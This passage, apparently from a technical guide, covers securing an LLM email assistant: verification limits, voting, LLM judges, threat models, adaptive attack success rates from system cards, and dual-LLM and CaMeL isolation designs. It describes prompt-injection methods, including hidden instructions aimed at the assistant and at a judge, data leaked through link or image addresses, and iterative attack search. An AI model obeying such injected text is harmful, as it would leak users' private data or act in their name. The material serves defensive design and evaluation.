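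Nobody can prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more troublesome, because it has a correct proof. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

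Reading the statement can take a lot of work. It was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. But the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that a prose version of the same argument is correct. In *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid motion with the Lean proof released alongside it, and find that the two don't correspond. The theorem checked in Lean still holds, but the check doesn't support the written argument. Similarly, after a checker confirms that Tuesday at three is free, a mail assistant may still write an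 email offering Thursday. The designer can prevent this by having ordinary software copy the time from the checked record into the message.

Most of an assistant's work has no complete specification. The designer can write rules for the time and recipient of a meeting reply, but no rule can determine whether the user wants the meeting. For the inbox summary, the designer would have to define "urgent" in a way that covers an email from a school, a landlord, or a colleague who writes "no rush" but needs a quick reply.

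Letting a model translate the user's request or the company's policy into logic is a shortcut that can change the meaning. *TOWARD SAFE LLM AGENTS* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies this step as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the original meaning. The survey rates the evidence for most of its main claims as very uncertain, so another benchmark could give quite different figures.

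The errors are also hard to spot, because models usually get the syntax right. For example, a model might translate the policy "don't share private calendar details with outsiders" as "no event titles in mail to external addresses". Software can enforce that rule perfectly, but the rule still lets the assistant send outsiders the location of every appointment. Someone who understands the policy has to read the rule, and should also test it on examples it ought to reject.

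### Certificates for a model's answer

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the propose-and-check design to ordinary answers. The method leaves the model unverified and proves facts about the structured calculations around it. Each answer comes with a certificate that anyone can recheck in Lean without access to the model, its prompt or its random seed.

The certificate for factual answers works in four steps. One model splits the answer into separate claims, each with a weight for its importance. Another model compares each claim with the retrieved documents and scores how strongly they support or contradict it. Fixed thresholds then label each claim as supported, contradicted, contested (both at once) or unknown. Finally, a gate releases the answer only if

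supported weight ≥ θₑ  and  contradicted weight + contested weight ≤ θᵣ

where the weights are shares of the total and the designer chooses the two thresholds. In an invented medical case, documents support 92% of an answer that recommends a drug. The other 8% is a claim that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's permitted range, which the drug's own label contradicts. A system that counted only support might release the answer. With θᵣ at 5%, the gate blocks it.

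A Lean proof shows that the gate follows this rule, but a model still judges whether a document contradicts a claim. Koomullil lists the accuracy of that judgement as an assumption, which the operator must test on labelled examples every month and whenever the model or the documents change.

Koomullil tested the gate on HotpotQA, a public set of questions whose answers draw on several documents, with contradictions planted in 264 answers and 203 answers left unaltered. The gate blocked all 264 altered answers. It also blocked 6.4% of the unaltered ones at the most lenient support threshold tested, and 22.7% at the stricter threshold registered for the study.

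The perfect detection rate probably also overstates how well the method works. GPT-5 scored the contradictions and was one of the three models used to choose which planted contradictions to keep, so the test favoured contradictions that GPT-5 could recognise. A simpler rule that used only the contradiction scores caught 97.7% and blocked 4.4% of the unaltered answers. Most of the detection therefore seems to come from GPT-5's judgement, while the proof ensures that the system handles that judgement as promised.

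When the gate blocks an answer, the system can look for the most valuable set of claims that meets every constraint, and release only those. In one of Koomullil's worked examples, an answer contains a diagnosis, a drug, a dose frequency, an allergy check and a follow-up date. The documents contradict the allergy check, so the system drops it, along with the drug that depended on it and the unsupported follow-up date. The remaining claims, the diagnosis and the dose frequency, meet every written constraint, so the system releases them. But the user now has a dose frequency for a drug that the answer no longer names, because nobody wrote a constraint linking the dose frequency to the drug.

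A gate that checks file operations, and so belongs with limits on tool calls, failed in a similar way in a trial. It blocked 12 of 18 unsafe actions (67%), short of the 95% target. The other six went through because no rule in force prohibited them.

### Voting and shared errors

Where no rule can settle whether an answer is right, designers often ask several times and take the majority. If three runs err independently, each with probability e, the chance that at least two are wrong is

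3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

When e is 0.1, this gives the 2.8% mentioned earlier. The chance of a wrong majority is at most this high, because two wrong runs may give different answers and so form no majority.

The calculation holds only if runs err independently. Suppose that every run makes the same mistake on a share s of messages, perhaps because the wording is misleading, and that each run errs independently with probability e on the rest. If a single run still errs 10% of the time overall, then e = (0.1 − s) / (1 − s), and the chance of a wrong majority is at most s + (1 − s)(3e² − 2e³).

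| Messages that every run gets wrong | Error of one run | Error of a majority of three, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Taking a vote among more runs reduces only the errors that are independent between runs. If every run misreads the same 5% of messages, a vote among a hundred runs still fails on those messages.

Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors, but it doesn't eliminate them. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three produced the same code and missed a change in meaning. In C, adding one to the largest possible integer has no defined result, while Python returns a larger number. A vote among the models would not have caught this. One example can't show how often this happens, so a designer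 who relies on voting should measure how often the models are wrong together on real tasks.

When all three runs read the same hostile email, the attacker can deliberately cause the same error in each, and voting can even help a well-tuned attack. Voting can protect against a hostile document only if the voters read different sources and the attacker controls a minority of them, but the contents of a single email usually have only one source.

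A system can also treat disagreement between runs as a warning sign and withhold any answer on which its samples differ. In Koomullil's HotpotQA test, a version with five samples caught only 29% of the planted contradictions and blocked 26% of the unaltered answers, so it barely distinguished the two. The test may understate how well the method works, since the errors were planted and didn't arise from the model's own uncertainty. But an error that the model makes every time produces no disagreement, and the comparison with documents won't catch it either if the documents contain the same error.

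### A second model as the judge

Another common design asks a second model to judge whether the answer is good. The judge can assess qualities that no written rule captures, such as whether a summary conveys the point of an email. But an LLM judge is not a checker in the sense used here. It may accept an answer on one run and reject it on the next, and it may miss the same errors as the first model. Sigloch and Benzmüller left model self-checking out of HAIMEDA because, they argue, it inherits the biases that produced the errors. They based this argument on earlier research and ran no comparison, so their results don't show how much worse a judge would have done.

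The judge is also exposed to hostile text. To decide whether a summary is faithful, it has to read the original email, including any instructions an attacker hid there. An attacker can write one instruction for the assistant and another for the judge. If the designer shows the judge only the summary, the email can't influence the judge directly, but the judge can't check the summary against the email either. The summary may still contain the attacker's instructions.

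A judge can still be useful for sorting drafts or choosing which ones a person should read. Its error rate then needs measuring against human labels. That measurement gives only a statistical guarantee, which doesn't cover an email written to fool the judge.

### Retrying without doing things twice

After a rejection, the assistant usually tries again. Retrying is harmless when the assistant has only drafted text, but if an earlier attempt sent an email or booked a room, a retry can repeat the action. The same thing happens when the mail server sends a message but its confirmation gets lost, and the assistant treats the message as unsent.

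Actions that may be retried therefore need to be idempotent, which means that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a meeting's start time to three o'clock is idempotent, but moving it an hour later is not. Sending an email isn't idempotent by itself, but software can make it so by giving each intended message an identifier and refusing to send a second message with the same identifier.

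The surrounding software has to create the identifier and tie it to the task, for example "the reply to this meeting request". If the software compared the text of outgoing messages instead, it would miss the duplicate, because the model will probably word its second attempt differently. An even simpler approach is to finish all drafting and checking before the first irreversible action. The designer should also limit the number of attempts, because each retry gives a hostile email another chance to work. After the last attempt fails, the assistant can show the user the original request and explain which check failed.

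## Writing the threat model and measuring resistance to attack

To judge whether an assistant resists attack, the designer must first describe the attacker. This description, called a threat model, covers what the attacker wants and knows, which inputs they can write to, how often they can try, and what they see after each attempt. Without it, a claim such as "resists 99% of prompt injections" means little, because nobody can tell which attacks the percentage refers to.

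### The mail assistant's attacker

For the mail assistant, the designer can begin by listing every input and asking who could have written it.

| Input | Who can write to it | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | One message |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | One invitation |
| Web pages | The page's owner, and often people who post on it | The assistant has to open the page |
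| Stored memory | The assistant, and so indirectly anyone whose text it has read | One earlier success |
| The user's request | The user, or someone who persuades the user to paste text | A trick played on the user |
| The developer's instructions | The developer | Outside this threat model |

Stored memory is easy to overlook. If a hostile email gets the assistant to save a false note about the user's preferences, the note can affect later sessions even after the user deletes the email.

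The designer then lists what the attacker might want. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections from jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around the model designer's rules. Injections are the main threat to the mail assistant. An outsider may want to get the account number, or to make the assistant send a message in the user's name, move a meeting or give a misleading summary.

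Each attacker goal in the threat model needs a test for whether the attack succeeded. Software can detect an account number in an outgoing request, but it can't easily detect a summary that makes a fraudulent email seem urgent. Developers therefore tend to count harmful actions when they test agents, so a low attack success rate in these tests doesn't show that the assistant's summaries are safe.

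*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that could be used to extract data through indirect injection without any interaction by the user. A threat model for the mail assistant therefore can't assume that the user will have to click on something or will have a chance to notice the attack.

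The methods an attacker can use depend on their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. An attacker with full access can read the model's weights and compute how each change to the input affects the output. An attacker with partial access sees the probabilities of the outputs, and one with the least access sees only the final text. If the mail assistant runs on a rented model, outsiders usually have the least access. If it runs on an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights.

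In all three cases, Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has plenty of computing power. Security engineers have long made the first assumption, since designs tend to leak and attackers can often become customers. Under the second, a defence doesn't count as secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of GPUs.

An attacker's attempts are hard to limit over email. A mail server can block a sender after ten suspicious messages, but the attacker can open another account or write to other people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on tests done before the models' release, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works once in a thousand attempts, the attacker can expect about one victim, even though each user faces only one attempt.

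Feedback helps the attacker improve. If the assistant opens a page on the attacker's site, the attacker can see in the server log that the email worked. If it replies to a meeting request, the attacker learns how it responded to particular wording. The attacker learns nothing from a private summary. In the public challenge that Irarrázaval ran, the assistant had instructions not to reply, so participants had little to learn from. Against a commercial product, an attacker can get feedback by opening an account, sending hostile emails to their own inbox and watching what happens.

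The finished threat model for the mail assistant might read as follows. The attacker is an outsider who can send any number of emails and invitations and publish web pages. They have their own account on the same service and know the assistant's instructions and defences. They can't change the user's request, the developer's software or the mail server. They succeed if private data reaches someone the user didn't choose, if the assistant sends or changes something the user didn't ask for, or if a summary misrepresents a message in the attacker's favour.

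### Training, marking and detecting

Several defences are meant to make the model less likely to follow hostile text. They don't limit what the assistant can do, so when they fail, the attacker can use every tool the assistant has.

The easiest defences change only the input, so they work even with a rented model. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as putting special delimiters around trusted text and telling the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so the mail assistant would read "summarise my inbox" both before and after the emails.

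A developer can train a model to resist attacks by generating many of them and training the model to continue with the original task when its input contains one. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are two published examples. Developers hope that a model trained on sufficiently varied attacks will also resist new ones.

A detector is a separate classifier that looks for injected instructions. In many of its products, Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes, which inspect the result of each tool call before the model acts on it. Detectors can raise false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but flags 1% of ordinary mail. In 10,000 emails, it will flag about 100 harmless messages and, most likely, the one attack. If it blocks everything it flags, the user loses those 100 harmless emails. If it only warns the user, they will soon learn to ignore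 the warnings.

An attacker who knows about the detector has a harder task, because the text has to get past it and still steer the model. But the attacker writes the text that the detector checks, so they can keep changing the wording until it passes.

### Why fixed tests were misleading

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, stated with the number of attempts allowed. Many developers of defences measured it on a fixed list of known attacks and reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust their attacks to it. The attackers broke all twelve, most with success rates above 90%.

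Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, keeps the promising ones and uses them to guide the next round. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the best candidates so far. In another, the researchers train the attacking model on the scores. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, since people often find attacks that programs miss.

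AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks while reading planted instructions. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompting defences like these and the kinds that worked without them.

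Fixed tests hid this weakness partly because their attacks were written to work on earlier models. The developer of a defence can study these attacks, and may even tune the defence on similar examples. A low score then shows that the defence stops those attacks, but not how well it would withstand the worst input an attacker could find.

Some developers had gone further and run automated attacks, but they usually applied a general-purpose method unchanged, with little computing power. Researchers studying image classifiers had made the same mistake years earlier, and other researchers regularly broke their published defences with variants of simple attacks.

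The 90% figure shows that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. The same caution applies to runtime monitors, the software that allows or denies tool calls, so they need adaptive tests of their own. But the figure doesn't show that nine in ten hostile emails would succeed against a real inbox. Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break each defence and did not measure the resources needed. They also tested each defence in isolation, using different benchmarks, so their results can't rank the defences or show how well several would work together.

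### The effect of repeated attempts

Attackers seldom stop after one failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as pass@k.

Developers often publish both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, so this formula can be tested. A scenario is one task paired with one goal for the attacker. The figures in the first row of the table come from the news site VentureBeat, which took them from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026. The other figures come from the Fable 5.1 card. All the tests ran without defences specific to prompt injection.

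| Test | Attempts | Success per attempt | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 card | 200 | 17.8% | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 200 | 9.26% | Almost 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 200 | 0.3% | 45% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser | 10 | 2.64% | 23% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5, fixed attacks | 15 | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success rate in every row. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts a 78.6% chance of at least one success by about the eighth attempt, but the attacker in the February test needed 200 attempts to reach that rate.

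The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder for the attacker than others. Suppose the user makes ten kinds of request equally often, and a hostile email works half the time on two of them and never on the other eight. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts a 65% chance of success in ten attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed on the two vulnerable kinds and always fail on the rest, so the actual chance is about 20%.

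In general, if pᵢ is the success rate in scenario i, we want the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all scenarios. This expression rises more and more slowly as pᵢ increases, so its average can't exceed its value at the average pᵢ. The two are equal only if k is 1 or pᵢ is the same in every scenario.

The lower figure understates the risk to a user who makes one of the vulnerable requests. In the example, that user faces a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. An attacker who can predict the request will also aim for the vulnerable kinds, and "Summarise my inbox" is particularly easy to predict.

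The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because it doesn't account for learning between attempts. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and feedback raises that chance by one percentage point each time, the attacker has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With a constant 1%, the chance would be under 10%. A designer should look for success rates measured at several numbers of attempts, along with the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, instead of extrapolating from a single rate.

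### Coding, computer use and browsing

The Fable 5.1 card, from September 2026, gives separate figures for several kinds of work. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an adaptive attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. In computer use, the model operates a graphical screen directly. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding or computer-use scenario and ten at each browsing scenario. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

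| Work and attacker | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, attacks developed on an older Claude model | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

In the coding and computer use rows, the safeguards were the probes that inspect tool results. In the browsing row, the safeguard was auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

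The two coding rows show how much the result depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, but ran it on the same 40 scenarios. For another model, Claude Opus 5, the attack success rate rose from 2.68% under the earlier attacker to 90.93% under the stronger one. A designer who had seen only the first figure would have thought the model quite robust.

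With the stronger attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded dropped only from 38 to 36. Probes like these could stop most of a careless attacker's emails, but they would do much less against someone willing to try 200 times.

In a separate Gray Swan benchmark, built from 1,804 attacks that people had submitted in public competitions, computer use was more vulnerable than coding, the opposite of what the table suggests. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Tool use is the closest match to the mail assistant, which reads text and makes structured requests. But these attacks were fixed, and Gray Swan chose them because they worked on many models, so the 0.0% result is weak evidence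 that the assistant would resist an attacker who targets it specifically.

The overall figure on that benchmark, 1.0% after 15 attempts, was the lowest of any model tested. The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison leaves out models that had been targets in the competitions, since attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse. Anthropic notes that the other companies' public services may include additional safeguards.

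The browser result of zero also calls for caution. The attacks came from tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had tuned them to get past auto mode. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat the probes and the action classifier independently. If each missed 5% of attacks and their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 0.25%. However, an adaptive attacker would search for one text that gets past both. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is also consistent with a small true success rate, so the result needs a statistical bound.

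### When a safeguard changes the result

Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse seem to have made the system more vulnerable to attack. Classifiers screen requests for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and when one blocks a request, an earlier model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that fell back to it, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, every successful attack also came through the older model.

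This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks if it had answered every request. The classifier diverts requests that look like hacking, and these may include the attacks most likely to work. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the fallback made almost no difference: attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time through the older model and 0.07% directly. Fewer than 10% of the benchmark's tool-use runs fell back, so a mail assistant would probably trigger the cyber classifier much less often than a coding agent.

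The figures for the previous model show why a rate must be reported with its exact configuration. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the June system card for Claude Fable 5, gives an adaptive attack rate of 0.41% in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card gives 9.70% for the same model. The later test included the fallback for the first time, which probably explains part of the increase but may not explain all of it, because the June figure for Opus 4.8 was only 2.09%. The attacker or the settings may also have changed.

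Designers should be just as careful about applying old results to a new release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models. Like their predecessors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards. An assistant that moves to Fable 5.2 needs tests of that model, with the fallbacks and probes its users will have.

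OpenAI reports its results differently. According to Cross, its October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol are 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. Direct attacks therefore succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts, and indirect ones about once in 35. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a mail assistant because its attackers write the emails, not the user's request. At that rate, the formula for independent attempts gives a 25% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is probably somewhat too high if the test scenarios vary in difficulty.

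Two months earlier, the indirect rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Two related models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. The fall to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol suggests progress, if OpenAI used comparable tests. TechRepublic adds that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. Comparing them with Anthropic's figures also can't show which company's model is safer, because the attackers and tasks differ. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and readers assessing that model can start with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

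### How realistic the strong attacker is

Anthropic describes the threat model behind its Shade tests as "deliberately permissive". The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. The company argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. By that argument, a rate of 56.87% is a stress-test result and a poor guide to what users will experience.

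The argument is strong for a private system with unusual tools, because an outsider who doesn't know which tools a company's internal agent has, or what employees ask it to do, can't properly rehearse an attack. The argument is weaker for a mail assistant sold to the public. An attacker can buy a subscription, practise on their own inbox without alarming anyone, and guess that most users will ask for a summary. They may therefore have finished the 200 attempts before they email the first victim.

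Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in warning against relying on fixed lists of attacks, so the developers and their critics agree on more than a reader would expect from the headline figures. They differ mainly on how much an attacker is likely to know. The designer of the mail assistant answered that question in the threat model by assuming the attacker has an account on the service, and should therefore give more weight to the adaptive results than to the fixed benchmark.

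A designer can also run such a test on the finished assistant. The testers need the real instructions, tools and safeguards, a budget of attempts that matches the threat model, and permission to change their approach after each failure. They should record how many attempts each success took. A test that stops after an afternoon doesn't show whether the assistant would resist a longer attack.

### Whether training can end prompt injection

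Training has made models more resistant to known attacks. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, which was released about three months later. If progress continued at that pace, successful attacks of this kind would soon be very rare.

Even so, OpenAI thought it unlikely that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection, which it compared to scams and social engineering in its post on hardening the Atlas browser agent. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise thinks it may never be possible to remove the weakness entirely, because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. David C advises designers to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do.

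The two organisations give different reasons. OpenAI compares attackers to fraudsters, who keep inventing new tricks. David C bases his argument on how models work, and the theorem by Pant and colleagues supports it if the overlap they assume inside the model exists. A new kind of model that enforced a boundary between instructions and data would answer his objection. It would not prevent every deception, because an email can mislead an assistant without containing any instruction, for example by stating a false deadline.

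Whether a low success rate is good enough depends on the scale of the service and on what a successful attack can do. Suppose further training brought the success rate of the best available attack down to one in 10,000. A person with one inbox might reasonably accept that risk. A company with a million users would expect about 100 victims each time someone sent the malicious email to all of them, and each victim could lose whatever the assistant can send.

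Training and detectors are still useful because they stop many attacks and make the rest harder. But when designing the mail assistant, it is safer to assume that some email will eventually control what the model outputs. The designer then has to make sure that such an output can't send the account number anywhere.

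## Separating the model that plans from the content it reads

Prompt injection does the most damage when the model that reads a hostile email also chooses which tools to call. A designer can separate these jobs by having the assistant choose its actions before it opens any email, or by having one model choose the actions and another read the email.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind such designs, which is that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to meet this standard reliably, so each of their six patterns rules out some tasks.

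| Pattern | What it forbids | Tasks it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model never sees the results of its actions | Requests that match a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results can't add or change actions | Tasks with steps known in advance, such as mailing today's schedule to the user's boss |
| LLM map-reduce | The model that reads a document has no harmful tools and can't affect how the assistant handles other documents | Sorting many documents, such as finding this month's invoices |
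| Dual LLM | The planning model never sees untrusted text, and the reading model has no tools | Tasks that pass extracted text from one tool to another |
| Code-then-execute | Nothing the assistant reads can change a program written beforehand | Longer tasks with conditions and loops |
| Context-minimization | The user's request doesn't stay in the context while the model writes its answer | Looking things up for users who may be hostile, such as quoting a price for a car |

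Most of these patterns protect the choice of actions better than their content. In the schedule example, the assistant commits in advance to one calendar lookup and one email. A hostile calendar invitation can't add a second email, but it can alter the body of the planned one. Map-reduce can be stricter if the model that reads each file is allowed to answer only yes or no. A hostile file could then still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by sending a real invoice.

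The simplest form of plan-then-execute fixes only the set of tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the benchmark of the same name, which most later designs also use. The benchmark has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace with mail and a calendar, the chat service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases, in which the agent encounters an injection while it works. Ordinary code then checks the agent's answer and the state of the mailbox or bank account to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was met.

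In a test by Debenedetti and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the tools it needed before reading anything, and the software withdrew the others. With this defence, 7.5% of attacks succeeded. It works well for the inbox summary but does little for the meeting request, which needs the same mail tool as the attack. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. They add that if the context carries over between requests, an injection could tell the model to wait until a later request makes the tool needed for the attack available.

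### Two models and a controller

The dual-LLM pattern keeps the mail tool available but hides the email from the model that can call it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes text between them under placeholder names. A summary of the latest email takes four steps:

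1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and reports that the step is complete.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller puts the text on the screen.

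The privileged model never sees the email or the summary, so instructions hidden in either can't reach it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "meeting request" or "newsletter". The controller can then confirm that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model. A hostile email can still cause the wrong choice, but it can't add text to what the privileged model reads.

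The user still sees what the quarantined model writes. If that model also receives private data, a hostile email can make it encode the data in the address of a link or an image. The data leaks when the user clicks the link or as soon as the image loads, so the controller should allow only approved addresses. The model's output could also persuade the user to copy the data into a web page. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake in the controller could expose the privileged model to untrusted text.

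The meeting request shows a more basic weakness. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the latest meeting request and tell the organiser when the user is free that day. The privileged model plans to fetch the email thread, have the quarantined model extract the organiser's address and the proposed day, look up the calendar, and send the free times to that address. The organiser is a colleague, but an attacker on the same thread has added a different address for replies.

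The quarantined model may well return the attacker's address. If it does, the privileged model can't detect the change because it receives only a placeholder, and the controller sends the user's free times to the attacker. Every step is in the original plan, but one uses the wrong address. The account number stays safe because no step in the plan passes it to the quarantined model or the mail tool.

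### How CaMeL checks values

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on the values. The name stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", where a capability is a tag that records where a piece of data came from and who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it turns a request into a program. For the meeting request, a simplified program might be:

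```
thread  = get_latest_meeting_request()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the organiser's address", thread)
day     = ask_quarantined_model("Find the proposed day", thread)
events  = read_calendar(day)
times   = free_times(events)
send_email(recipient=address, body=times)
```

The privileged model writes this program from the user's request alone, in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs it one step at a time. Whenever the program computes one value from another, the interpreter carries the tags over. In this example, the tags might be:

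| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| thread | Email | The user and the people on the thread |
| address, day | Email, through the quarantined model | The user and the people on the thread |
| events | Calendar | The user |
| times | Calendar, and email through the choice of day | The user |

The interpreter checks each tool call against a policy before running it. Reading mail and the calendar is always allowed. Sending mail might require that the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, such as the user's request or contacts, and that the recipient is allowed to read everything in the body. Here the call fails both tests, because the address came from an email and only the user is allowed to read the free times. The interpreter can refuse the call, or show the user the unfamiliar address and ask for approval.

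The same policy stops the reply even when the quarantined model returns the right address, because the program is still sending calendar data to an address it took from an email, and the tags are identical. A designer could ask the user to approve every such reply, but Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start saying yes to everything. For this task, it is probably better to have ordinary software take the address from the sender field of the original request, and to write a policy that lets that person see the user's free times. If the mail server verifies senders, text in the thread can no longer change who receives the reply, but it can still change the day, so the colleague may receive free times for the wrong date.

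Someone also has to write and maintain these policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to do this. A designer selling the mail assistant would have to supply sensible defaults.

The split also improves privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's machine. The company that supplies the privileged model then sees the user's requests but none of the mail.

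### What the separation costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Stricter policies can make the loss much larger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each and without attacks. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise figures, but a second model showed a similar drop, from 70.8% to 37.5%. Some of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which a strict policy forbids.

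A fixed policy can block a legitimate payment and allow one that an attacker has altered. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines a CaMeL rule that allows a payment only if the recipient's details come from the user and the recipient is allowed to see all the details of the payment. If the user asks to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the account details come from the email, not the user. If the user asks to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price on the web. A hostile page can inflate that price, and the rule still allows the payment because it doesn't check where the amount came from.

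Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, in a small programming language whose security theorems have machine-checked proofs. Its planner can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable, and a reviewer can find that mark in the program. Randori completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 when its policies were on and there was no attack.

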